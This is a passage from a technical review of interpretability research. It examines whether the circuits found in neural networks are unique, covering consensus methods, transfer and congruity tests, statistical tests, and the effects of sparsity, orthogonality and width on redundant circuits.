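| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
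| MLP neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Researchers would therefore find nearly the same circuit for every prompt if they studied a model's components, but a different circuit for almost every prompt if they studied its neurons.

Component circuits are stable partly because they consist mostly of MLP blocks, and a model has few of these. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP blocks, so the top 10% is 23 nodes. In the two Gemma models, 93.5% and 98.5% of the nodes in EAP-IG's circuits were MLP blocks. Any two sets of 23 blocks chosen from 26 share at least 20, which gives an overlap of at least 0.77 even if the tasks have nothing in common. Similarly, the circuits for all six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B shared 17 components, and 14 of these were MLP blocks.

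The low reuse of neurons is harder to interpret. The model may use different neurons for different prompts, or scores from single prompts may be too noisy to rank neurons reliably. Some neurons might also be interchangeable, with different ones reaching the top 10% on different prompts. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and only the last would be redundancy.

The few neurons that do recur are important. As a control, Li and Subramani ablate a random set of parts matched to the circuit in number and type. They define necessity as

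necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

Neuron circuits had an average necessity of about 51 points, but ablating the IOI neuron circuit had no effect on IOI. For Boolean logic, the same components recurred from prompt to prompt but had low necessity, so a circuit can be stable across prompts without being important to the task.

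In a preliminary test on Gemma 2 2B, circuits made of learned features were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent across prompts. This is limited support for the idea, which researchers often hope is true, that learned features will avoid the drawbacks of both units.

### What a consensus circuit leaves out

If single runs are unreliable, an obvious remedy is to combine many of them and keep what they agree on. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, does this for attribution graphs, whose nodes include learned features and whose edges have weights that estimate their direct effects on one prompt. The method computes the graph once and prunes it with several combinations of thresholds for nodes and edges. Each edge then gets a stability score:

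stability = (pruned versions that contain the edge) / (all pruned versions)

Edges with a score of 1 form the consensus circuit. Parekh calls edges that score at least 0.5 but less than 1 "contingent" and treats the rest as noise. A combination of thresholds that keeps few nodes must keep many edges. If each combination were stricter than the one before, the consensus circuit would be identical to the circuit from the strictest combination.

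With nine crossing combinations, the consensus contained about one-fortieth of the edges that appeared in any version, but it kept 81% of the total edge weight in Gemma 2 2B and 89% in Llama-3.2-1B. In a patching test on 20 prompts, the nodes of the consensus circuit shifted the output 57% as much as the nodes of all versions together. Random sets of the same size reached 20%, so the consensus does pick out important parts.

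The fraction of runs that include a component can't separate noise from real alternatives, because both have scores below 1. For example, suppose a network needs a neuron h together with either a or b, so its minimal circuits are {h, a} and {h, b}. If half of the runs return each circuit, the consensus is {h}, which doesn't work. If 60% of the runs return {h, a} and the rest return {h, b}, a majority vote gives a working circuit, but b looks like noise.

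Counting how often edges or neurons appear together would help. Two unrelated parts that each appear in half of the runs should appear together in about a quarter of them, whereas a and b never appear together. Scoring each edge separately loses this information.

The CIRCUS score also has a narrower scope than its name suggests, because CIRCUS varies only the pruning thresholds. It doesn't resample the prompts or change the attribution method. If two features had identical roles, the graph would give them the same weights, so the pruned versions would tend to include both or neither.

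In an analysis with three combinations of thresholds, only 2.5% of the edges appeared in every version, and the contingent edges carried 45% of the total influence. Elsewhere, the paper reports that the core of the same size carried 78%. These figures add up to more than 100%, so they can't be shares of the same total. That core comes from nested thresholds, so the contingent edges were those that survived the middle setting but not the strictest, and they weren't necessarily alternative routes.

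In *The Parliament in the Model*, a blog post about the method, Parekh describes the discarded edges as mostly noise but adds that unstable edges may mark redundant pathways. If even a few do, a study of uniqueness should not discard them.

The same concern applies to *Certified Circuits*, which leaves out neurons that get split votes across its 1,000 runs. On five benchmarks, its circuits were more accurate than those from a plain majority vote, which suggests most of the excluded neurons weren't needed. But two interchangeable neurons, each chosen in half of the runs, would also get split votes and be left out.

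### Different edges, same computation

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested directly whether circuits that look different compute different things. Each prompt contained five random words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and the model had to produce the sixth word. Four conditions each drew words from a different band of frequency in the training data, and a control condition sampled from all four bands in proportion to natural frequency. For each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they ran ACDC on three independent draws of words per condition, which gave 75 circuits.

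The repeated draws measure how much circuits vary between runs within the same band. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band had an average overlap of 0.385, and two from different bands had 0.366. In the smallest model, the averages were 0.795 and 0.763. Word frequency affects which edges ACDC selects, but only slightly compared with the differences between repeated runs.

The circuits also worked on one another's words. In the four larger models, they averaged 88–96% on the band they came from and 86–95% on the others. Transfer was uneven in the largest model, where circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on the more common words, but circuits from the more common bands scored only 72% on the rarer words. The researchers attribute this to size, since the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the common-word circuits' edges. With a tolerance of a few points,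 the common-word circuits would not count as working circuits for rare words.

A second test started with the edges common to all five conditions and added edges that the paper calls specific to one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 points on that band and by 73.3 points on the others, while adding the same number of random edges raised it by one point. Transfer efficiency, the gain on the other bands divided by the gain on that band, was 97% in this model and 81% in the smallest.

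This may overstate how well edges found in only one band transfer. The gain on a circuit's own band equals the difference between the common edges and the full circuit, and the paper reports that edges found in only one condition add almost nothing. The added edges therefore probably included everything in the circuit outside the common core, including many edges that other bands' circuits would also contain.

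A small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points remained for a circuit's own frequency band. It almost vanished under zero ablation, but accuracy in the larger models also fell to nearly zero, which left little to compare. Under mean ablation, the advantage was not statistically significant, although in the largest model it was nearly 5 points, more than under resampling. The experiments are stronger evidence against a large specialisation by word frequency than against a small one.

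The researchers also swapped internal activations between prompts from different bands. At the best layer, the output followed the imported activation at least 94% of the time in the four larger models, and the rate was almost the same whether or not the two prompts came from the same band. But in two of these models the best layer was the last one, where the activation already determines nearly the whole output, so a successful swap reveals little about how the model produced that output.

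The common core is more direct evidence of a shared mechanism. It contains many of the heads that copy text by a known two-step method. Previous-token heads record which word came before each word, and induction heads use this record to find the earlier passage and copy what followed. In the largest model, all 25 heads with the induction pattern were in the core.

In the largest model, however, that core is far from a complete circuit, while the edges common to most conditions nearly form one. We would expect this if ACDC kept different edges from interchangeable sets in different runs. A strict consensus would then discard those edges, even though the computation needs some of them.

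A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave similar results. Transfer efficiency was 94–99%, and circuits from different frequency bands overlapped about as much as circuits from repeated runs on the same band.

### Checking that the test can find a difference

A test that finds no difference is convincing only if it would have detected a real one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on a cue at the start of the prompt, the model had to either copy a word from earlier in the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven of the models learned both rules. In six of those, ablating attention heads damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and ablating MLP blocks did the reverse.

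| Result in the six models | Same rule | Different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Average overlap | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Transfer | 0.999 of the original accuracy | 58% accuracy |

Two random circuits of the same sizes would overlap by about 0.14. Adding the edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other, and transfer efficiency was slightly below zero. The procedure can therefore detect different computations, at least when they differ as much as attention-based copying and a lookup table.

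Transfer across frequency bands doesn't show that the Pythia models have only one way to copy. The test detects only mechanisms that specialise in different inputs. If a model ran two copying mechanisms in parallel and each handled every word, circuits for both would transfer perfectly, and the test would not distinguish them.

Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish between unstable extraction, several equivalent minimal subgraphs, and a model with several independent pathways. Their results support the first two and are compatible with the third. They say that establishing the third would require targeted ablation of several circuits.

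Their removal results provide some evidence against separate copies. Removing a circuit from the full model reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of the 75 cases and to at most 0.44% in the others, so the remaining edges didn't contain another mechanism that could take over under this ablation. The results don't rule out alternatives that share an essential part, like {h, a} and {h, b}, because removing either circuit would remove h.

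### When the evaluation keeps extra edges

Differences between circuits can also disappear if the experimenter keeps every edge that leaves a chosen node instead of only the selected edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this source-level evaluation, as opposed to edge-level evaluation.

For the edges common to all five conditions, source-level evaluation raised accuracy by 22 points in the smallest model and by 85 points in the largest, from about 12% to about 97%. Most of the accuracy in the largest model came from edges that the search had not selected, so reporting only the 97% figure would make the common core look like a nearly complete circuit.

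Source-level evaluation can hide a real alternative, because it treats two circuits that use different edges between the same nodes as the same circuit. It can also make an incomplete circuit look like an alternative, because its extra edges can help it pass the test.

### Comparing mechanisms without naming them

Transfer tests compare what circuits do on particular inputs. Sun and Toneva try to compare the underlying algorithms without first identifying them. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other.

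Their procedure takes two models and makes variants of each by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm unchanged. It then checks whether a model's internal activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. Closeness here means how well a linear map can convert one set of activations into the other. If both models use the same algorithm, a model's own variant should be closer only about half of the time. If p is the share of comparisons in which it is closer, the score is

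congruity = 1 − |2p − 1|

which is 1 when p is one half and 0 when a model's own variant is always closer.

They checked the congruity score on transformers they had programmed by hand to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list, and two looked for duplicates by counting. They tested 100 variants of each algorithm, and variants of the same algorithm had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between a sorting and a counting algorithm.

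For IOI, pairs of models had an average congruity of 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but only 0.13 across the two families. This agrees with earlier studies that found one circuit in GPT-2 models and another in Pythia models. However, Pythia-160M was unusually similar to GPT-2 medium, and Pythia-410M to GPT-2 small, and these exceptions are unexplained.

A researcher could in principle use the same score within one model by running two of its circuits as if they were separate models. But circuits from one network often share many components, so their activations might be similar even if they work differently. Sun and Toneva warn that the score can fail when different algorithms produce similar activations, or when variants of one algorithm differ widely. The method also requires knowing which components lie outside the mechanism. If a second working circuit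 is among them, altering those components may destroy the alternative the researcher wants to detect.

### Statistical tests for one circuit

An earlier proposal tests a single circuit against an ideal. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, define three strict tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each score higher than the other on about half of the prompts. The share may differ from one half by up to 0.1.
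- Independence: once the circuit has been removed, the scores of what remains should be statistically independent of the full model's scores.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should change its score more than removing an edge that the experimenter added at random.

They applied the three tests to six published circuits. Two came from transformers compiled from known programs and passed all three. A circuit for induction, the kind of copying described above, passed independence and minimality. A circuit for Python docstrings passed only minimality. The IOI and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small failed all three tests. About 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit and half of those in the greater-than circuit could be removed without making the circuit less faithful.

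Two further tests compare a circuit with random ones. The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, so they are far from arbitrary even though they fail the strict tests. Removing any of the four circuits from trained models did more harm than removing a random circuit of the same size drawn from the rest of the network.

Passing the strict tests is limited evidence that a circuit is ideal. The equivalence and independence tests start from the assumption that it is and reject this only if the data contradict it, so a circuit passes more easily on a small dataset. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss a bad circuit. The equivalence test also ignores how far the circuit's scores are from the model's, so a circuit that scored far above the model on half of the prompts and far below it on the other half would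 pass.

None of the tests looks for other circuits, which is their main omission when it comes to uniqueness. Shi and colleagues present this as a practical difference from the earlier criteria of Wang and colleagues, which required a search. In the network that needs h and either a or b, the circuit {h, a} meets all three ideals because it matches the full network, neither of its neurons is superfluous, and removing both leaves only b, which can't do the task. The circuit {h, b} meets all three ideals for the same reasons.

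The independence test comes closest to detecting an alternative, because a second circuit in the rest of the network would usually produce scores related to the model's. But the test can fail when the score records only right or wrong. If the model and the rest of the network are both always right, both scores are constant and therefore statistically independent. The circuit then passes even though the rest of the network can do the whole task.

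Removing the parts of {h, a} from the full network one at a time would reveal the alternative, because the network still works without a.

### What a report should contain

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely publish the average overlap between bootstrap circuits and the variability of their errors, along with the effect of changing the settings and the corruption. Bayat Makou and colleagues ask for edge-level scores, transfer tests and at least three extractions, or five for models with a billion parameters or more. Those are good defaults for circuit discovery in general. To judge a claim about uniqueness, a reader needs somewhat more:

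- The unit, the inputs, the ablation and the tolerance, and whether the experimenter kept only the selected edges.
- The size and error of every circuit, next to the errors of random circuits of the same size under the same ablation.
- The overlap between repeated runs, the overlap expected by chance, and the number of shared edges, which shows whether one circuit contains another.
- The results of at least one other discovery method on the same prompts.
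- Each circuit's score on the inputs used to find the others, and on inputs where the proposed mechanisms should give different answers.
- The edges that a consensus procedure dropped, and how often they appeared together.
- The effect on the full network of removing each circuit, and of removing each part of a circuit by itself.
- A case with known alternatives in which the same procedure finds them, if the claim is that there are none.

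Studies of several models need to report results for each model separately. When Bayat Makou and colleagues pooled their five models, the share of edges common to all conditions correlated with circuit size at 0.96, but the correlation within individual models averaged 0.01.

Meeting these requirements takes a lot of computation. Extracting the 75 copying circuits took about 736 hours of GPU time, and many laboratories could not run that many searches on a large model. Removing each part of one minimal circuit from the full network takes much less computation. Researchers who claim uniqueness because every removal broke the network should also explain why adding parts never breaks a working circuit.

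## Judging claims that sparsity or orthogonality makes circuits unique

Researchers would have less need to test circuits for uniqueness if they could train networks to have only one circuit per task. They could try making the weights sparse, so that most are zero, or making the neurons' weights orthogonal, so that no two neurons respond to the same pattern. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* (ICLR 2026) examined both approaches in small multilayer perceptrons trained on Boolean tasks, varying the architecture and the training to see when several equivalent circuits emerged.

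L1 regularisation (a penalty that makes weights sparse) and orthogonalisation were only weakly correlated with uniqueness. Wider hidden layers had significantly more equivalent circuits. Task complexity strongly predicted non-uniqueness, and networks trained on simpler tasks had one causal pathway but more redundant circuits.

These findings come from the study's abstract, which doesn't give the rule for counting circuits or the size of any correlation. The counting rule matters because the same change to a network can raise the count under one rule and lower it under another.

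### L1 and zero-weight edges

L1 regularisation adds a term to the loss:

loss = task loss + λ × (sum of the absolute values of the weights)

The penalty pushes every nonzero weight towards zero with the same force, however small the weight is, so weights that contribute little end up at zero or very close to it. Ordinary weight decay pushes less as a weight shrinks, so it tends to leave many small weights.

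There is good reason to expect L1 to remove duplicates, because merging them can lower the penalty. Suppose a network has one input, which is 0 or 1, and three hidden neurons that copy it. The network adds their outputs and returns "yes" if the sum exceeds 1.5. All six weights are 1, so they total 6. A single neuron with an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 3 would contribute the same amount to the sum, but its weights total only 4. The total is lower because merging removes two incoming weights. If the penalty covered only outgoing weights, merging the neurons would not reduce it.

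In the original network, a subset of edges works if it includes at least two of the three complete paths, and 10 of the 64 subsets do. After the merger, a subset works if it includes both edges of the remaining path. The other four edges now have zero weight and can be included or left out, so 2⁴ = 16 subsets work.

| What the experimenter counts | Three copies | After merging |
|---|---|---|
| Working circuits, all six edges as candidates | 10 | 16 |
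| Working circuits, only nonzero edges as candidates | 10 | 1 |
| Minimal circuits | 3 | 1 |

L1 would have left this network with a unique minimal circuit, but counting every working circuit would make the network seem less unique, because zero-weight edges can be added to a circuit without changing its output. If the study counted every working circuit, L1 could reliably remove alternatives and still show a weak correlation with uniqueness, which would be a reason to change the counting method. If the study counted only minimal circuits, the weak correlation would suggest that L1 seldom removes alternatives, which would be a reason not to rely on it.

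A correlation can also be weak because a strong effect changes direction. Mild L1 may do nothing, moderate L1 may remove duplicates, and very strong L1 may set every weight to zero. The network then gives the same answer to every input, and so does every subset of it. In the 18-edge XOR network that Méloux and colleagues searched, all 262,144 subsets would then match the network. A study therefore has to exclude networks that fail the task, or compare circuits with the correct answers as well as with the network.

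L1's reputation for finding a single answer comes partly from a different problem, recovering a circuit's weights from examples of its inputs and outputs. *Fine-Grained System Identification of Nonlinear Neural Circuits* (2021) used L1 to try to do this for a sparse circuit in simulations inspired by the retina. The recovery succeeds if the fitted weights match those of the true circuit. If the true circuit had two routes that could each perform the task, a perfect reconstruction would include both.

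### Orthogonal weights

Two neurons have orthogonal incoming weights if the products of their corresponding weights add up to zero. For example, (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) are orthogonal because −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. None of these four weights is zero, so weights can be orthogonal without being sparse, although the abstract lists orthogonalisation among methods that induce sparsity.

Exact orthogonality rules out exact duplicates, since two identical nonzero weight vectors can't be orthogonal. It also rules out some neurons that are not duplicates. One way to compute XOR with ReLU neurons is

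ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Both neurons have incoming weights of (1, 1) and differ only in their biases. Neither could replace the other, but orthogonality forbids the pair.

The larger difficulty is that a layer has room for only as many orthogonal directions as it has inputs. With two input bits, at most two neurons in the first hidden layer can have nonzero weights that are orthogonal. A wider layer can't meet the condition, so training can only reduce a penalty for departing from it. A typical penalty adds up the squared cosine of the angle between each pair of neurons. If n neurons have weight vectors of length 1 and d inputs, with n at least d, the lowest possible average is

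average squared cosine = (n − d) / (d(n − 1))

With two inputs, the lowest possible average squared cosine similarity between pairs of neurons' weight vectors is 0 for two neurons, 0.33 for four and 0.47 for sixteen. Randomly chosen directions average 0.5, so an orthogonality penalty can barely improve on chance in a layer of sixteen neurons.

The penalty doesn't even prevent duplicates in such a layer. Four neurons with directions 45 degrees apart reach the minimum of 0.33. The layer also reaches it when two neurons read only the first input and the other two read only the second, because two of the six pairs then have a squared cosine of 1 and the other four have 0.

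Duplicates in the first layer can produce duplicates in the second. Suppose the second layer also has four neurons, and each copies a different neuron from the first. Their incoming weight vectors are (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on, which are orthogonal, but the neurons form two pairs with identical activations. This network has the lowest possible penalty in both layers and still contains two separate copies of everything it computes.

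Orthogonality could therefore be only weakly related to uniqueness in networks with few inputs, whatever the counting rule. The abstract doesn't specify which weights were orthogonalised or how strictly. Results for each layer, along with its number of inputs, would show whether the method could have worked.

### Simpler tasks and similar networks

Simpler tasks could leave one pathway but more redundant circuits if "pathway" means something like a minimal circuit and "redundant circuits" include padded ones.

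For example, if a network with the same 18-edge architecture only had to output the first input bit, it could use a single path of three edges and leave the other 15 at zero. It would then have one minimal circuit and 2¹⁵ = 32,768 working ones, whereas Méloux and colleagues found 85 working circuits in the network that computed XOR. The circuit for the simpler task would be far more unique than the one for XOR if we count minimal circuits, but far less unique if we count working ones. "Redundant" could refer to these unused edges or to duplicate neurons, and reporting the number of minimal circuits would distinguish the two cases.

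Evidence from recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, seems more favorable to L1. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang and Rajan (2026) trained 3,400 networks on four tasks, including remembering a value across a delay and tracking a position. They compared networks that differed only in their random starting points. L1 made these networks more alike in their weights, how their activity changed over time, and their outputs on sequences twice as long as those in training. More complex tasks made activity and outputs more alike but weights less alike.

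Huang and Rajan asked whether separate training runs reach the same solution, while the ICLR study asked how many circuits one network contains. These are different kinds of uniqueness, since fifty networks could be identical and each contain the same two circuits. Part of L1's effect on the weights could also come from making them smaller, because halving every weight in two networks halves the distance between them, though that wouldn't explain the more similar outputs. L1 may well be useful to someone who wants a mechanism that recurs across networks, even if it doesn't leave each network with only one circuit.

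### Four meanings of sparsity

Claims about sparsity are easy to confuse because researchers use the word for at least four properties:

- Weight sparsity means that most of a network's weights are zero.
- Activation sparsity means that few neurons are active on any one input.
- Circuit sparsity means that a small part of the network is enough for a task.
- Feature sparsity means that each feature is rarely present in the inputs.

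A network can have one of these properties without the others. In the earlier parity example, which uses one detector for each pattern of ten bits, activations are extremely sparse because only one of the 1,024 detectors is active at a time. But the circuit is large because it must include all 512 detectors for odd patterns.

Feature sparsity can increase the sharing of neurons between circuits, so it doesn't imply that circuits are separate. *Compressed Computation* (2025) studied small networks that had to compute AND for every pair of inputs, with a hidden layer narrow enough to force them to reuse neurons for several circuits. Reuse causes less interference when inputs are sparse, because circuits that share a neuron are rarely active together.

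A circuit can become sparser during training without a sparsity penalty. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) tracked subject–verb agreement in Pythia models during training. In most of them, the number of important neurons at the subject's position kept falling after the models had learned the task, and levelled off about halfway through training. Mostly the same neurons stayed important, which suggests that one circuit shrank during training, rather than that the models switched between several.

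A smaller circuit is easier to describe, but being small doesn't make it unique. If one part of a network's only minimal circuit becomes unused, the network still has only one minimal circuit. The number of working circuits doubles, because each can now include or omit that part. A network could also have several minimal circuits that are all very small.

### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used weight sparsity to get simple circuits. They trained language models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also imposed mild activation sparsity, with about a quarter of activations nonzero. They argue that when neurons have few connections, a model is less likely to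 use more neurons than necessary for a concept, which would be a reason to expect less duplication.

They wrote 20 tasks that each require a choice between two continuations, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that kept the task loss at or below 0.15 with all other nodes fixed at their average activations. The nodes were individual neurons and channels, which are much smaller units than attention heads. Circuits in the sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model with a similar pretraining loss, and the ratio held across a range of target losses. The circuit for closing strings had 12 nodes and 9 edges.

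Some of this reduction could come from measuring circuit size in edges. Ten neurons that each read from the same ten channels have 100 edges in a dense model, but only about ten if one weight in ten is nonzero. A replication described in the blog post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* avoided this problem by counting nodes. The sparse models still had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, but on the third, only two of the sparse models did.

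Pruning a trained network doesn't seem to have the same effect as imposing sparsity during training, as Gao and colleagues did. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) removed weights from image-recognition transformers. The pruned models' circuits looked far simpler when measured by their weights, but at matched fidelity they contained a slightly larger share of the network's nodes than the dense model's circuits, by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points in four pruned models. Imposing sparsity during training may give a model more opportunity to reorganise its computation.

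Gao and colleagues tested whether their circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. Removing a circuit's few nodes from the full model severely impaired performance on the task. This result is evidence against a complete spare circuit elsewhere in the model, although a spare could exist but fail because of interference from other parts. It doesn't rule out an alternative circuit that shares an essential node, like {h, a} and {h, b} in the earlier example. They didn't search for a second circuit, so the 16-fold figure measures how much smaller the circuits are, not how many exist.

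Gao and colleagues found duplication inside one circuit. To predict whether a list should end with one bracket or two, a model counted open brackets in an attention layer and wrote the result to one channel. The next attention layer wrote a highly correlated signal to the same channel. Setting the second signal to zero raised the pretraining loss by 0.004 per token, but replacing it with a linear function of the first raised the loss by only 0.0007. They therefore removed the second signal and strengthened the first to compensate.

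This resembles the two identical neurons with a threshold of 1.5, where neither works alone until someone doubles its outgoing weight. The simplified circuit isn't strictly a subset of the model, since it contains a strength the model never learned. It reasonably describes what the two layers do together, but it doesn't show that the model would still work if either layer were removed.

### A hundred searches of one sparse model

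The replication gives more direct evidence about alternatives. The experimenter trained weight-sparse models on short stories and tested them on a simplified version of indirect object identification. In prompts like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him" or "her" to match the first name. The pruning data included only prompts in which the two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's.

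The experimenter ran the search 100 times on one model with different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the required loss. They then tested the circuits from those runs on prompts with two names of the same gender. Many of the circuits gave the correct word almost no probability, as we would expect if they relied on the second name, while others did much better. The full model was right on 81% of these prompts, so it can't have relied mainly on the second name.

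This model therefore contained at least two kinds of circuit that worked on the pruning data, so weight sparsity hadn't made the circuit unique. The circuits also disagreed on new inputs, so they weren't interchangeable. But the result doesn't show that the intact model used both methods, because the search may have built some of the circuits.

A control experiment makes that concern more serious. The experimenter changed a pronoun task so that the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, a rule the model had no reason to learn. The search still found a circuit with over 95% accuracy, though it had about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task. The difference in size is some evidence that the real task's circuit reflects what the model learned. But if the search can find a circuit for an arbitrary rule, it can probably also find circuits for the real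 task that the model doesn't use.

The ablation method may contribute to this. The replication used zero ablation because it usually gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues used mean ablation. Normalisation may also contribute by amplifying what remains after ablation. When the experimenter fixed the normalisation at its values in the intact model, circuits became much larger. They also generalised better in the larger of the two models tested but worse in the smaller.

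### Comparing sparse and dense models

Showing that sparsity makes circuits more unique would require repeating the circuit search in matched dense and sparse models and comparing how much the results vary in each. Sheng and Fu (2026) made part of this comparison in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*. They trained 416-million-parameter transformers to predict the next step of simple logical proofs, with between 0% and 90% of the weights fixed at zero.

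Repeated searches of the same model gave overlaps of 0.78 to 0.80, but this by itself is almost no evidence that the circuit is unique. In the model with 75% of its weights at zero, random selections of the same size overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77. The measure compared the ten highest-scoring groups of connections, and there were evidently few groups to choose from. The searches weren't arbitrary, though, because they ranked the groups more similarly than chance would predict.

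Sheng and Fu also compared the dense model with the 75% sparse one. On prompts that both models solved, the models' ten most important attention heads overlapped by 0.67. But many heads had equal scores, and the program broke these ties in numerical order. When Sheng and Fu broke them at random, the overlap fell to 0.03. A fixed tie-breaking rule can make a choice among equally ranked parts look like agreement on one circuit.

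### Small circuits in ordinary models

Weight sparsity isn't necessary for a small circuit. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary dense model. They used the activations of neurons inside the MLP blocks as nodes, instead of the blocks' outputs, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With relevance patching to rank the neurons, about 200 were enough for nearly perfect scores on two measures. If m is the average gap between the logits of the right and wrong verb forms, the measures are

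faithfulness = (m of the circuit − m with everything ablated) / (m of the model − m with everything ablated)

completeness = (m of the rest − m with everything ablated) / (m of the model − m with everything ablated)

An ideal circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, which means that the circuit does the whole task and the rest of the model does none of it.

Completeness is a partial test for alternatives, since a spare circuit elsewhere in the model would normally raise the completeness score. But it can't detect alternatives inside the circuit. In the network with two identical neurons and a threshold of 0.5, {a, b} has perfect scores on both measures, although either neuron can do the job alone. Arora and colleagues' selection method makes this more likely because it takes the neurons with the highest scores, and two duplicates with equal outgoing weights would have equal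 scores and tend to enter together. Taking more neurons from the same ranking enlarges the circuit but never produces an alternative to it.

In another experiment, more relevant to uniqueness, they rescaled the activation of a single neuron in layer 23 on 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" In most cases, this changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state. If setting the neuron to zero is enough to cause this change on a question, the neuron is a breaking set by itself, so under monotonicity every working circuit for that question includes it. The rest of the circuit could still have alternatives.

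The same approach could test the small circuits in weight-sparse models. The string-closing circuit has only 12 nodes, so an experimenter could first confirm that it is minimal and then remove each node separately from the full model. If the model still closed strings correctly without one of these nodes, it would have to contain a second minimal circuit.

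## Judging claims that larger networks hold more redundant circuits

A wider network has more room for spare copies of a circuit. It also has more subsets to test, so there are more chances that one will work. Either could explain why the ICLR 2026 study found more equivalent circuits in networks with wider hidden layers. Méloux and colleagues also varied network width, and their counting rules are explicit enough that we can see how much the counting itself might contribute.

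### From two neurons per layer to five

They trained each network to compute a single logic gate, such as AND or XOR. The networks had two inputs, two hidden layers of k neurons each and one output. For each k from 2 to 5, they counted explanations in both ways described earlier, as interpretations of working circuits and as perfect placements of algorithms among the neurons.

| | k = 2 | k = 5 | Increase |
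|---|---|---|---|
| Median explanations, starting from circuits | 38 | 910,000 | 24,000-fold |
| Median explanations, starting from algorithms | 8 | 3,700 | 460-fold |
| Edges in the network | 10 | 40 | 4-fold |
| Subsets of edges | 1,024 | 1.1 trillion | 1.1 billion-fold |

The researchers had reasons to expect the number of explanations to either rise or fall with network size. It could fall because a larger network might leave most of its neurons inactive. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. The medians exclude networks with no explanation.

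The network has 2k edges from the inputs, k² between the hidden layers and k to the output, or k² + 3k in total. Going from k = 2 to k = 5 adds 30 edges. If a network kept the same minimal circuit and never used the new edges, it would have 2³⁰ (about a billion) times as many working circuits but no new way of computing the gate. The published totals rose much less, so most of the new edges can't have been harmless additions to circuits that the search counted.

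We can't tell from these totals how many more circuits the wider networks had, because the 910,000 explanations are interpretations, and one circuit can have thousands. Wider networks allow circuits with more neurons, and the number of interpretations grows exponentially with a circuit's size, so larger circuits could account for much of the 24,000-fold rise. In a separate experiment, adding noise to the training inputs lowered the average number of working circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the average number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000.

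Each interpreted circuit has at least one interpretation, so the totals put an upper limit on the number of such circuits. The median network at k = 5 had at most 910,000, or fewer than one for every million subsets of edges. The median network at k = 2 had at least one among 1,024 subsets. The share of candidates that the search accepted therefore fell by a factor of roughly a thousand or more. This doesn't prove that the wider networks were less redundant, because some working circuits had no interpretation and the search skipped the densest candidates.

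Skipping them may also have inflated the rise. The search tested only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network's components. If we count edges, a circuit can keep at most six of the ten at k = 2, but 27 of the 40 at k = 5. One standard way to compute XOR here uses seven edges. Both inputs connect to each of two first-layer neurons, those two connect to one second-layer neuron, and that neuron connects to the output. The search would therefore miss this circuit in the narrowest network but accept it in the widest.

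The totals that start from algorithms have a similar problem. Suppose an algorithm has two intermediate variables, each stored in its own set of hidden neurons. Each of the 2k hidden neurons can then belong to the first variable, the second or neither, so there are at most 3²ᵏ placements. As k rises from 2 to 5, this limit grows 729-fold, from 81 to 59,049, which is more than the observed 460-fold increase.

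Some of the extra placements probably involve neurons that really are alike. For the second of their XOR networks described earlier, Méloux and colleagues list 12 perfect placements of four formulas. Two neurons in the first layer can be swapped, as can two in the second, and these swaps account for all the placements beyond one per formula. But interchangeable neurons aren't necessarily spares. A single neuron has a perfect score only if overwriting it changes the output whenever the algorithm predicts a change. If another neuron compensated for it, some of those changes wouldn't happen, as when b compensates for a in the two-neuron network at threshold 0.5. A long list of perfect placements in single neurons is therefore, if anything, evidence that the network would not keep working without them.

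### Giving the same network more to do

Méloux and colleagues also kept the width at three neurons per layer and trained networks to compute between one and six gates at once, with a separate output for each. The number of explanations per gate fell significantly as the number of gates rose from one to four, but did not change significantly beyond four.

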